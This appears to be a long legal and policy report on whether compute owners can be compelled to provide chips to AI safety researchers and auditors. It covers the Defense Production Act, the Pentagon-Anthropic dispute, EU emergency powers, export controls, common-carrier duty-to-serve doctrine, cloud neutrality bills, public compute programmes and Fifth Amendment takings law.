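Priority orders deal with one purchase at a time, but the Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation can require a company to set aside capacity for priority orders that haven't arrived yet. For example, the department could in theory require each large cloud provider to keep 1,000 chips free for government safety tests.

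The government used this power during the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminium and copper. It has barely used it since, according to Baker's research, so courts have had few chances to define its limits. Using the power to reserve chips would also be wasteful if tests are rare. At $3 per chip-hour, 1,000 idle chips cost about $26 million a year in lost rent, enough for some 65 audits at $400,000 each. An agency could get the same chips with less legal trouble by signing a long lease, provided Congress gave it the money.

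Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government has no other way to meet defence needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. A national scheme for sharing out AI chips would need those findings, but a single order for 900 chips probably wouldn't.

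None of this helps the renting researcher unless an agency hires them and authorises them to use its rating. The in-house team's situation is even further from the Act's normal use. An agency could buy computing time from the team's employer, but it would be for the agency's own tests.

### What happens to the customer who loses the chips?

If the provider fills the government's order by delaying a startup that had reserved the 900 chips, the startup may miss a product launch and sue for breach of contract. Section 707 of the Act protects the provider from damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Congress exempted this section from the Act's expiry date, so it stayed in force during the 2025 lapse.

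The protection may also cover informal government pressure. During the Vietnam War, an aircraft maker delivered airliners late because it put military work first, partly at the government's informal request. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the law could excuse those delays. A cloud provider would still be wise to ask for a formal order, because without one it would have to prove that the government's request caused the delay.

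Section 707 doesn't require the government to pay the startup or reimburse the provider. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of the herbicide Agent Orange asked the government to cover what they had spent on settling veterans' claims. The Supreme Court ruled against them, saying that the section gives companies immunity but no right to be repaid. Whether anyone could claim compensation for a taking is a constitutional question.

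### Demanding information about compute

Section 705 lets the government require reports, inspect records and property, and issue subpoenas to administer the Act or study the country's industrial capacity. President Biden used this power in his 2023 executive order on AI. Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report on their training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

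Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it never gave anyone compute. It required developers to report test results, so a developer that had denied its safety team chips would have had fewer results to report. A better version might require records of how much compute the developer gave to safety tests and which requests it refused. Officials would then know about a refusal, but the records would not reverse it. Section 705 also expires with most of the Act, unlike section 707.

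### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get an AI model on its own terms. Anthropic's contract banned the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead invoke the Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

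After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors couldn't do any business with it.

That ban could have become the most drastic refusal of compute in this subject. Anthropic rents almost all its computing power. Read literally, the ban would have stopped defence contractors, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from renting machines to Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military. Any audit running on those machines would have stopped too. A preliminary court order blocked the ban within weeks, so SpaceX, another defence contractor, could lease its Memphis data centre to Anthropic that May.

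In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She pointed out that a few days before ordering the boycott, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security and not a threat to it. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy its AI from someone else.

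The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a separate procurement statute, and it has so far won the case over that exclusion. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't revive the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

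On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

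Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act would have allowed what Hegseth threatened. Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on what the government asks for. If it wants the existing Claude under different contract terms, it can argue that the product stays the same and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell a version without them to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government here.

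Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York denied the FBI's request, though the government relied on an older and vaguer statute.

Safety testers sometimes make similar requests, as OpenAI's outside investigators did when cybersecurity filters interfered with their work. An agency ordering an unfiltered version for testing would have a better case if the developer only had to switch off a filter than if it had to retrain the model. But if the agency succeeded, the Pentagon could cite the precedent to seek an unfiltered model for surveillance. Safety advocates should therefore probably prefer a statute written for audits to a broad reading of the Defense Production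 Act.

### Emergency powers in Europe

The EU Chips Act of 2023 also lets the European Commission issue priority orders, but only after EU governments declare a crisis. They can declare one if a serious chip shortage threatens essential products in critical sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Auditors' inability to find machines to rent wouldn't meet that test. The EU's single-market emergency law, which has applied since May 2026, covers a wider range of crises but gives weaker powers over suppliers.

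| Power | What it can reach | Who has to comply | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US priority order | Goods and services, including rented computing | Nearly any US supplier | On the limited grounds above |
| US allocation | Materials, services and facilities | Nearly any US supplier | Largely untested |
| EU Chips Act priority order | Chips and related products | Plants with a special EU status, and companies that accepted this duty in return for public money | If it lacks the capacity or would suffer particular hardship |
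| EU single-market emergency request | Crisis-relevant goods, excluding chips | Companies that accept the request | Yes, before accepting |

Even in a declared crisis, the Chips Act wouldn't give an auditor access to computing power. The Commission could order a European plant to make chips for a hospital or a data centre, but Nvidia's leading AI chips come mainly from TSMC's plants outside Europe. Like American law, the Act protects a company that breaks other contracts because it had to fill a priority order.

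National governments can move faster. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. China then restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, and European carmakers ran short of them. The minister suspended the order after about seven weeks. The order was meant to secure the supply of chips but helped cause a shortage, and other supply orders could backfire in the same way.

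### Should American buyers get the first chips?

The GAIN AI Act, introduced by Senator Jim Banks in 2025, would have required companies to certify that American buyers had first refusal on advanced AI chips before selling them to China or another country of concern. The Senate passed it that October as part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia objected that it already served American customers fully, and Congress left the measure out of the final law in December. Any version still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

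The Commerce Department adopted a milder form of the idea in January 2026. Companies applying to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China had to show that the sales wouldn't leave American customers short. The department also capped each product's shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

A right of first refusal would help a university that could afford to buy a cluster. A researcher who wants to use eight chips for two weeks would benefit only if more American supply made cloud providers less selective about the work they accept, because a provider could buy the extra chips and still refuse the experiment. A large developer would have the same right to buy the chips as a safety institute, and much more money to spend on them.

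### When the owner has to refuse

The law requires owners to refuse some researchers. An American cloud provider generally can't rent a server to a researcher living in Tehran without permission from the US Treasury, even though Llama is free to download and the research might make everyone safer. Exceptions for internet communication probably don't cover renting eight AI chips for two weeks. The provider can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know where the customer was.

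That strict liability encourages providers to refuse more people than they have to. The Iran sanctions apply to people in Iran or ordinarily resident there, and to certain named people and organisations, so an Iranian citizen who has settled in California is usually free to rent a server. A provider that rejected every customer with an Iranian passport would gain nothing under the sanctions and could face a discrimination claim under California's Unruh Act.

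US export controls restrict shipping chips abroad more than renting them out remotely. An American company needs a licence to ship an H100 to a university in Beijing. It usually doesn't need one to let the same university use an H100 in Virginia over the internet, because the Commerce Department has long treated remote computing as a service, not an export of the machine. The exception is when the provider knows the customer is working on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In May 2025 the department warned that this exception can cover training AI models for Chinese companies.

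In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use as well. If the bill became law and the department wrote rules under it, a Chinese safety researcher could lose access to American machines, even for an experiment on a model that anyone can download. The rules could exempt small jobs or approved safety work, but the bill doesn't require them to.

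### Four jobs for cloud providers

Customer checks could also apply to researchers in friendly countries. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would also have allowed the department to order providers to restrict accounts linked to serious hacking. The department has not made the proposal a binding rule.

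The reporting requirement would probably not have applied to the researcher renting chips. At realistic speeds, 2,688 chip-hours on H100s come to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 25,000 times less than the interim threshold of 10²⁶ in Biden's order. A researcher in Berlin would still have had to prove her identity. That is a small burden for most people, but a larger one for someone who studies a powerful company's model and would prefer not to be identified.

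The proposal belonged to a wider plan to regulate AI through the companies that own the machines. Heim and colleagues set it out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gave cloud providers four roles. The law has adopted them unevenly:

- **Securers** protect models and data centres from theft and attack. EU cybersecurity law already requires cloud providers to manage these risks, though it has no special standard for the weights of a frontier model.
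- **Record keepers** collect information about who uses large amounts of compute. The United States briefly required reports on the biggest clusters and then revoked the order. China requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, for security reasons that go well beyond AI.
- **Verifiers** check who their customers are and what they are doing. The American identity rule is still a proposal. Sanctions law leads providers to screen customers, but it doesn't ask them to check whether an experiment is safe.
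- **Enforcers** cut off customers who break the rules. Providers already have to do this under sanctions law. No general American statute tells them to cut off a developer for skipping a safety audit.

Under this plan, a provider mostly helps the government monitor and stop its customers, and it could easily stop an honest researcher studying malware. If Congress makes verification compulsory, it could reduce that risk by letting researchers register experiments in advance and by protecting providers that serve them in good faith. A provider would still be free to refuse a registered researcher unless Congress also required it to serve them.

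## Is compute different enough from other capital to justify a duty to serve?

Compute is different enough from ordinary machinery to justify a duty to serve if its owner already rents it to the public, which makes it more like a railway than a lathe in a private workshop. A duty to serve is a legal obligation to supply all qualifying customers on fair terms. It would suit cloud providers much better than developers that keep their clusters for their own work, and most current proposals make this distinction. The argument is weakest on necessity, because someone who wants eight chips for two weeks can usually find another supplier.

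### Why railways have to carry strangers' goods

The owner of a lathe can leave it idle all year and refuse to cut a part for anyone. Tradesmen in England once had less freedom to refuse customers. In *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), Chief Justice Holt wrote that a traveller could sue a blacksmith who refused to shoe his horse, because the smith had publicly taken up a trade that people relied on. Over the next two centuries, courts narrowed this duty to innkeepers, carriers and a few other businesses.

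The main test for a common carrier is whether the business holds itself out to the public. A company that offers to carry anybody's goods is a common carrier and must carry them, whereas a company that runs lorries for its own goods is a private carrier and can turn away everyone else's. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. FCC* (1976), a federal appeals court added that a business isn't a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to deal and on what terms.

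Cloud providers both rent small servers at published prices to people who sign up online and negotiate privately with customers the size of Anthropic. A researcher who wants eight chips looks like a member of the public, but a provider that starts new accounts with a quota of zero could argue that it decides those requests individually too.

Courts have also asked whether the owner has a monopoly. In *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810), the London Dock Company had the only warehouses where importers could store certain wines before paying duty, so the court required it to store them at a reasonable price. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen grain warehouses, and the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap their charges because the business was "affected with a public interest".

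The last consideration is public necessity. Congress imposed duties on railways in 1887 and telephone companies in 1934 because farms, shops and households couldn't manage without their services. The Supreme Court made such regulation easier to justify in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), when it upheld minimum milk prices even though dairies were neither monopolies nor utilities. Congress therefore doesn't have to prove that a cloud provider resembles a railway before regulating it, though constitutional limits on taking property and compelling speech would still apply.

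In return for their duties, railways got benefits that included the power to force owners to sell their land. Many electricity companies got an exclusive territory. Data centres rarely get either, but many American states exempt them from sales tax. A state could offer the exemption only to providers that agree to serve all qualifying customers, and a company that disliked the condition could pay the tax instead.

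### How compute compares

| Feature | Lathe | Railway or power grid | Rented compute | Does it favour a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's use displaces another's | Yes | Yes, when full | Yes | Neither way, but a duty needs a rule for shortages |
| Strangers can share it easily | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few suppliers | No | Often one per area | Three firms hold more than 60% of the cloud market | Yes for huge jobs, barely for small ones |
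| Loses value quickly | No | No | Yes | Only if the customer pays full price |
| Can serve dangerous work | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the provider often can't tell | No, unless someone sets safety rules |

The clearest difference between compute and a lathe is that compute is easier to share. A stranger who borrows a lathe has to come into the workshop and may break the machine or get hurt, whereas a cloud customer never enters the building, and software separates one customer's work from another's. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) adds that compute is easy to meter and that providers can offer everyone the same service. It contrasts this with web search and social media, which companies tailor to each user and which states have struggled to classify as common carriers.

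Compute is less uniform than some claim. An hour on eight H100s linked by a fast network isn't interchangeable with an hour on eight older chips, and providers increasingly sell specialised hardware and software. A regulator would need to set a separate price for each kind of machine. That is more work than setting one price for electricity, but providers already publish hourly rates for hundreds of configurations.

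A chip-hour that one customer uses is unavailable to everyone else, just like a place on a full train. When railways ran short of coal wagons in the early twentieth century, federal regulators made them divide the wagons fairly among the mines. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad* (1910), the Supreme Court let the regulators count wagons carrying the railway's own fuel toward each mine's share, so a mine couldn't get extra wagons by selling coal to the railway.

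A similar rule for compute would count the chips a provider gives to its own AI division. If the provider could meet only 80% of demand, the researcher might get her server for about eleven days instead of fourteen. Giving her fewer chips instead of less time would be worse for her, because the server comes with eight.

Fast depreciation supports both sides. If a chip costs $30,000 and loses its value evenly over five years, it loses about $16 a day even when nobody uses it, so leaving it idle is a waste. But the owner has only those five years to recover the money and can't make up for a bad month later. At $3 an hour, the researcher pays $72 a day for each chip, so she is a good customer. A duty to serve her at that price would be much easier to defend than a duty to serve her at half of it.

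Danger doesn't automatically end a duty to serve. In *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad v. ICC* (1979), railways argued that they shouldn't have to carry radioactive materials as common carriers. A federal appeals court disagreed, because government rules already set out how to ship them safely. Cloud providers have no comparable rules for when an experiment with malware is safe to host. Writing rules with requirements such as no internet connection and secure deletion of the outputs would help researchers more than an abstract right to service.

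### Utility rules for the cloud

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes applying the law of railways and utilities to AI's supply chain. Cloud providers would have to serve all customers, with limited exceptions, and charge uniform public prices. Chip designers and foundries could also have to serve customers equally, at least while chips are scarce.

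They think governments should do this now. AI models change quickly, but the high costs that concentrate the supply of chips and cloud services have been fairly stable. If legislators wait until they understand a technology perfectly, its owners may by then be powerful enough to block any rules. Antitrust suits come after the harm, deal with one company at a time, and often depend on a company suing a supplier it needs.

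Under this proposal, the renting researcher could get her server at the published price unless her experiment fell under one of the regulator's exceptions. The outside auditor could also benefit, because Narechania and Sitaraman would consider extending the rules to AI models and their APIs. With that extension, a developer couldn't refuse to sell API credits to an auditor merely because it disliked her last report. It could still withhold an unreleased model, since it isn't selling that to anyone.

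Narechania and Sitaraman think separating cloud businesses from businesses that make AI models would stop a company from favouring its own products better than neutrality rules would. A regulator can easily see whether Amazon owns both, but has to investigate each complaint that Amazon treated a customer unfairly. Customers may also be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. But separation alone wouldn't help a safety researcher, because an independent cloud company could still choose its customers.

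### Who is "similarly situated"?

The most detailed proposal is the sample federal bill in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report. Under section 102, a cloud provider couldn't discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. It couldn't favour its own affiliates when supply is short, and it would have to publish its policies on refusing service.

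The bill covers providers of every size, so a newcomer with fifty chips would have the same duties as Amazon. It doesn't cover a company's use of its own private machines, so it wouldn't open a developer's research cluster to auditors or help the in-house team.

The researcher's claim would depend on which of the provider's other customers she resembles. If the provider rents eight-chip servers to startups, she could argue that she wants the same machines for the same time at the same price. The provider would answer that the startups, unlike her, aren't asking a model to produce malware. Her claim would be stronger if she compared herself with a security company that tests malware on the provider's machines. If the provider refuses everyone who does such work, it isn't discriminating among them, and her claim probably fails.

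Ramzanali also describes the rule as protecting customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", but those words aren't in section 102 of the sample bill. If they were added, a court could ask whether the researcher's experiment was reasonable, and a blanket ban on malware research might no longer decide her case. The provider would also have a clearer right to refuse criminals.

The enforcement provisions are strong. The FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and anyone injured by a violation could all sue. A private plaintiff who won would receive triple damages and legal fees. If the researcher had to go to another provider and pay $4 per chip-hour instead of $3, she would lose $2,688. Triple damages would come to $8,064, about what the experiment would have cost at the original price. She could also ask for an emergency order if she could show immediate and irreparable harm.

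The bill's ban on cloud credits would hurt researchers. It is meant to stop big providers from locking in startups, but it has no exception for universities or non-profits. Many academics run their experiments on free credits from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. As drafted, the bill would apparently stop a provider from giving a safety researcher free computing time. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts non-commercial research.

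### A regulator for the cloud

The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* would have a dedicated regulator make cloud infrastructure available to everyone on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, and audit and stress-test the providers. The largest technology companies would have to sell their cloud businesses. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also wants public money for compute for researchers, non-profits and others whom the market serves poorly.

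A regulator would suit the renting researcher better than a court, because few people would hire a lawyer over an $8,000 rental. She could file a complaint, and the regulator could ask the provider why it refused. The regulator could also use what it learned from one case to write a rule for similar cases.

Nie and colleagues suggest starting with the state commissions that already supervise electricity companies. These commissions know how to handle complaints and inspect prices, but a single computing rental can involve several states. A researcher in California might rent a server in Virginia from a company based in Washington State. A federal regulator would avoid arguments over which state's commission was in charge.

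For Europe, von Thun and Colville's *Taming the Hyperscalers* proposes a formal duty on cloud providers to give access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and a central EU body to supervise the dominant ones. This would fill the gap in the Digital Markets Act, whose fair-access rule doesn't cover the cloud. To help academics, the new duty would have to protect anyone who wants to rent a server, because a duty limited to "business users" could leave academics out again.

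### California's lost clause

California nearly adopted a mild version of these rules in a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Section 22605 of the July 3, 2024 version would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to provide a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule" for a given quality and quantity of access. It would also have barred operators from "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity in determining price or access". Developers that sold access to the most powerful models would have had the same duties.

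The clause was in the bill by March 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). A later text of *SB 1047* goes straight from section 22604 to section 22606. The only amendments after July 3 came on August 19 and 22, according to the California Legislature's history of the bill, so legislators must have dropped the clause that August. The later text still required cloud providers to identify customers who rent enough compute to train a very large model, but it gave providers no new duty to treat customers fairly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

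Section 22605 would have done little for the renting researcher. It would have covered only clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. Providers could still have enforced their acceptable use policies, because access was subject to their terms of service. Its ban on "unlawful discrimination" most naturally covers only discrimination that another law already forbids, and no law forbids turning away safety researchers. The published prices would have helped her compare suppliers but wouldn't have required any of them to accept her.

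She couldn't have sued under the clause either, since only the state attorney general could. The bill based penalties on the cost of training a powerful model, which makes little sense for a cluster operator that refuses to rent out eight chips.

But the July version expressly allowed operators to give free, discounted or preferential access to public bodies, academic institutions and non-commercial research. A future neutrality law should also allow this. Otherwise, a rule against favouritism could stop a provider from offering better terms to the people legislators most want to help.

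### Who decides who counts as a safety researcher?

Under a true duty to serve all comers, nobody would have to decide whether a customer's purpose was good enough, just as a railway carries passengers whatever their reasons for travelling. A researcher could rent a server if she could pay and had followed the safety rules, and the same rules would apply to a company testing its own chatbot.

Who counts as a safety researcher matters only if safety researchers get something extra, such as a discount, priority in the queue or permission to do work that the provider normally bans. Everyone then has a reason to claim to be one, and criminals could do so too. A frontier developer could plausibly describe much of its ordinary work as safety research, as the difficulty of measuring OpenAI's 20% pledge showed.

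Letting the provider decide who qualifies would be easy to administer, but it would defeat the purpose of a duty to serve, because the provider could refuse a researcher by saying that her work isn't about safety. Universities could vouch for their own staff, but that would exclude independent researchers. Regulators already vet researchers who want social media data under the EU's Digital Services Act, and they could also vet those who want computing power, though a check designed for sensitive internal data would be excessive for a two-week rental.

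It would be better to approve the experiment rather than the researcher. The researcher could submit a short plan describing the model, the kinds of output she expects and how she will contain them. An independent panel could approve common types of work in advance, so that most applicants would only have to fill in a form. The provider would have to accept an approved plan unless it could show a specific danger to its own systems. To set priorities in a shortage, the panel would also have to compare the value of different projects, which is much harder, though research funders do it all the time.

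### The case against a duty

In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) argue that governments should be cautious because competition seems to be working. They concede that the three biggest providers hold about 75% of the public cloud sector and almost all new AI projects on it. But they put more weight on investment, which they estimate at about $250 billion for AI in 2025, and on the growth of specialist companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. Nvidia has helped some of these companies with money and early access to its chips.

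The paper's list of which cloud companies AI developers use supports its argument. Of thirteen developers, eight use more than one of the five providers listed. Two of the other five developers, EleutherAI and Mosaic ML, rely on a provider outside the big three. The think tank that published the paper discloses that Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind it, and states that the two companies bear no responsibility for its contents. Their support is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but the list is based mostly on data from Britain's competition authority.

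Competition to supply AI developers does not guarantee that a safety researcher can get compute. Every provider wants a customer with a billion dollars, but all of them could refuse a researcher who has $8,000 and plans to generate malware in an experiment. At present she could probably find a provider, since AWS's terms appear to allow her experiment and many smaller companies rent out H100s. The case for a duty to serve would be much stronger if researchers could document that several providers had refused the same harmless experiment.

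The objection that a duty to serve would discourage investment is more serious for some proposals than for others. Cloud companies borrow huge sums to build data centres, and lenders prefer to see long contracts with big customers. When CoreWeave went public in 2025, it reported that 96% of its revenue the year before had come from committed contracts. Ramzanali's bill would ban discounts for committed spending, which would give customers less reason to sign such contracts. Congress could drop that ban and keep the duty to accept small customers at the list price.

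Compute providers face a scarcity problem that utilities usually don't. An electricity company can estimate how much power a town will need and build for it, but a frontier developer can find a use for almost any number of chips. Under a first-come, first-served rule, a few developers could book everything before the researcher arrives, leaving her without a server even though she was treated equally.

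A small reserve would work better. If a provider with 100,000 chips kept 1% of them for short, small jobs, it could run 125 eight-chip servers. If each experiment used one server for two weeks, the reserve could handle 3,250 experiments like hers a year. The chips needn't sit idle between experiments, because providers already sell spare capacity cheaply to customers who accept that they may lose it at short notice.

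The security objection is that a duty to serve would also protect attackers, and a provider often can't see what a customer is doing. Telephone law offers a partial answer that doesn't require the company to judge calls itself. Under a 1961 US statute, a telephone company must cut off a line after a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling. The customer gets reasonable notice and can go to court.

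That procedure is too slow for an AI agent that is attacking a hospital, so cloud providers would need to be able to disconnect a customer immediately in an emergency. A fair rule could require them to explain the decision within a day or two and restore the service if they were wrong. Nie and colleagues cite Amazon's suspension of Parler as an example of private companies having too much power. But few members of Congress would have supported a duty that forced Amazon to keep hosting posts encouraging violence days after the attack on the Capitol.

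### Public compute

A government that owns computers can offer them to researchers without forcing a private company to do anything. Several have started doing this, although none of the programmes below is known to reserve a fixed share of its computers for safety research.

| Programme | Who can use it | What it offers | Support for safety work | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | People at US universities, non-profits and public bodies, and small companies with federal grants | Time on public supercomputers and donated commercial services | The first call, in 2024, focused on safe and trustworthy AI | Reapply; court review is narrow |
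| CalCompute | Not yet settled | A plan for a public cluster | One of several aims | No procedure yet |
| UK AI Research Resource | Mainly researchers and smaller companies in the UK | Up to 10,000 chip-hours by its simplest route | Separate government grants for alignment research | Challenge the process, or seek judicial review |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | Organisations in participating European countries | 5,000 chip-hours for beginners, 50,000 or more for larger AI projects | No known quota | European Ombudsman or General Court |

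The amounts are generous for small experiments. The renting researcher's 2,688 chip-hours would fit inside the beginners' allowance in Europe. Isambard-AI, the larger of the UK's two main research machines, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If it did nothing else, it could finish the researcher's job in half an hour, the outside auditor's in about a day and the in-house team's in 48 days. The auditor would also need the developer to let the weights leave its machines, which most developers would refuse.

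Britain has made the clearest offer to safety researchers. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project with grants of up to £1 million each. AWS contributed up to £5 million in cloud credits. At $3 per chip-hour, the full £5 million would buy roughly 2.2 million chip-hours, about a third of what the in-house team alone wanted.

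Eligibility is a bigger obstacle for an independent researcher than the amount of compute on offer. The American pilot requires an institutional affiliation, so somebody working alone would have to join a university or non-profit. European programmes are also for organisations, though a one-person company in Berlin might qualify as a small business. Meyers and Bourreau note that public supercomputers often give access only for a limited time, which suits training a model better than running a service. Limited access is enough for a two-week experiment, but not for an auditor who wants to monitor a model all year.

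A public programme may also send the researcher back to the companies she was trying to avoid. Microsoft pledged $20 million of Azure credits to the American pilot, and anyone who uses them has to follow Azure's rules. Narechania and Sitaraman warned about this when discussing the plans for the national resource. They wanted the government to run its own machines, because buying time from the dominant cloud providers would strengthen those companies.

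Public computing centres have their own rules, and one run by a university may be as worried about malware as Amazon is. But a public body usually has to apply its published criteria and avoid unlawful reasons for refusing. A researcher refused in Britain can generally challenge how the funding agency handled her application, though not its scientific judgement, and can ask a court to review the decision if she acts within three months. EuroHPC is an EU body, so someone it refuses can complain to the Ombudsman, whose findings aren't binding, or sue in the General Court within two months. These routes are unlikely to get researchers access to chips quickly, but they might get them reasons for the refusal, which a private provider doesn't have to give.

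California's plan for a computing cluster, CalCompute, has become less focused on safety. Under SB 1047, the cluster's main purpose would have been research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models, and its planners would have had to design a process for choosing projects. The Economic Security Project, whose California director welcomed SB 53 in 2025, describes CalCompute under that law as infrastructure for startups, researchers and entrepreneurs. It also says the law creates the cluster, but according to an official bill analysis from the California Legislature, the law provides only for a framework, and only if legislators appropriate the money.

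Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a cooperative in which universities, non-profits and government would jointly own and control a research cloud, partly for work on safe uses of AI. No commercial provider could then raise the members' prices or take their ideas. An independent researcher would still have to persuade the members to let her in, but at least some of them would be doing similar experiments.

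## What constitutional limits would a compulsory access law meet?

The US Constitution would probably let Congress make large compute owners serve safety auditors, as long as the government paid for the computing time and gave owners a chance to object first. A law that took the time for free would be much more likely to be struck down. EU law gives legislators more freedom to require access.

Suppose Congress requires any company that controls at least 100,000 H100-equivalents to give accredited auditors 1 million chip-hours a year for safety tests. The auditors choose which models to test and can start as soon as they ask, without paying the company. For an owner with exactly 100,000 chips, this is about 0.11% of a year's capacity. The chip-hours would cover seven audits as large as the outside auditor's.

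### Has the government taken the chips?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts apply a lenient test when a law only restricts how owners use their property, and a strict one when the government takes the property for itself or gives it to someone else.

The lenient test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal lost its challenge to a landmarks law that stopped it from building an office tower above the station. Courts weigh the law's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A compute owner required to give up 0.11% of its capacity would almost certainly lose under this test, so it would argue for the strict one, under which even a tiny appropriation counts as a taking.

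*Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) concerned a New York law that required landlords to accept cable television equipment. The Supreme Court held that installing a half-inch cable and two small rooftop boxes on Loretto's building was a taking because the occupation was permanent, though the state's usual payment for such an installation was only one dollar.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the strict test to movable goods. Federal rules made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, as much as 47% in one season, to keep prices up. The Court said that a limit on sales wouldn't have been a physical taking, even if it had the same economic effect. By that logic, Congress could more easily order an owner to leave 1 million chip-hours unused than to give them to an auditor.

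The owner's best precedent is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). A California regulation let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a physical taking, because the state had taken part of the owners' right to keep people out by letting the organisers in. The length of the visits affected only how much the state owed in compensation.

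The government would reply that an auditor who sends jobs over a network doesn't physically enter the owner's property, and that the owner gets its chips back undamaged. But in an older case that *Cedar Point* relies on, the Court held that low military flights over a chicken farm took the farmer's property. An auditor's job also keeps everyone else off the chip while it runs, whereas the cable in *Loretto* left most of the roof free. The owner probably has the better argument, at least for a private research cluster.

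A cloud provider's takings argument is weaker because its business is open to the public. In *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), California required a shopping centre with 25,000 visitors a day to let people collect petition signatures. The Supreme Court applied the lenient test and found no taking, and *Cedar Point* kept that rule for businesses generally open to the public. A law that made cloud providers rent to auditors at the list price would therefore be fairly safe, as would most cloud neutrality proposals. *PruneYard* gives less support for requiring free chip-hours, because the shopping centre didn't have to give away its shops' goods.

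A law can be upheld even under the strict test if it provides for compensation. Congress made electricity companies let cable and telephone companies attach wires to their poles. In *Gulf Power v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court held that this was a taking but upheld the law because it gave the pole owners a way to get compensation.

### Inspection or appropriation?

The majority in *Cedar Point* said its ruling wouldn't turn ordinary health and safety inspections into takings. Owners have never had a right to exclude officials conducting a lawful search, so such a search isn't a taking. The government can also require access as a condition of a benefit such as a permit, if the condition has an "essential nexus" and "rough proportionality" to the effects of the owner's planned activity. The Court's examples of such conditions include inspections of pesticides, medicines and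 nuclear materials.

In his dissent, Justice Breyer doubted that this would protect every inspection programme. His examples ranged from food inspections to checks on preschools, according to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works* (2021) agreed that many common environmental and public health programmes might now be unconstitutional, and predicted that landowners would try to present more kinds of regulation as physical invasions.

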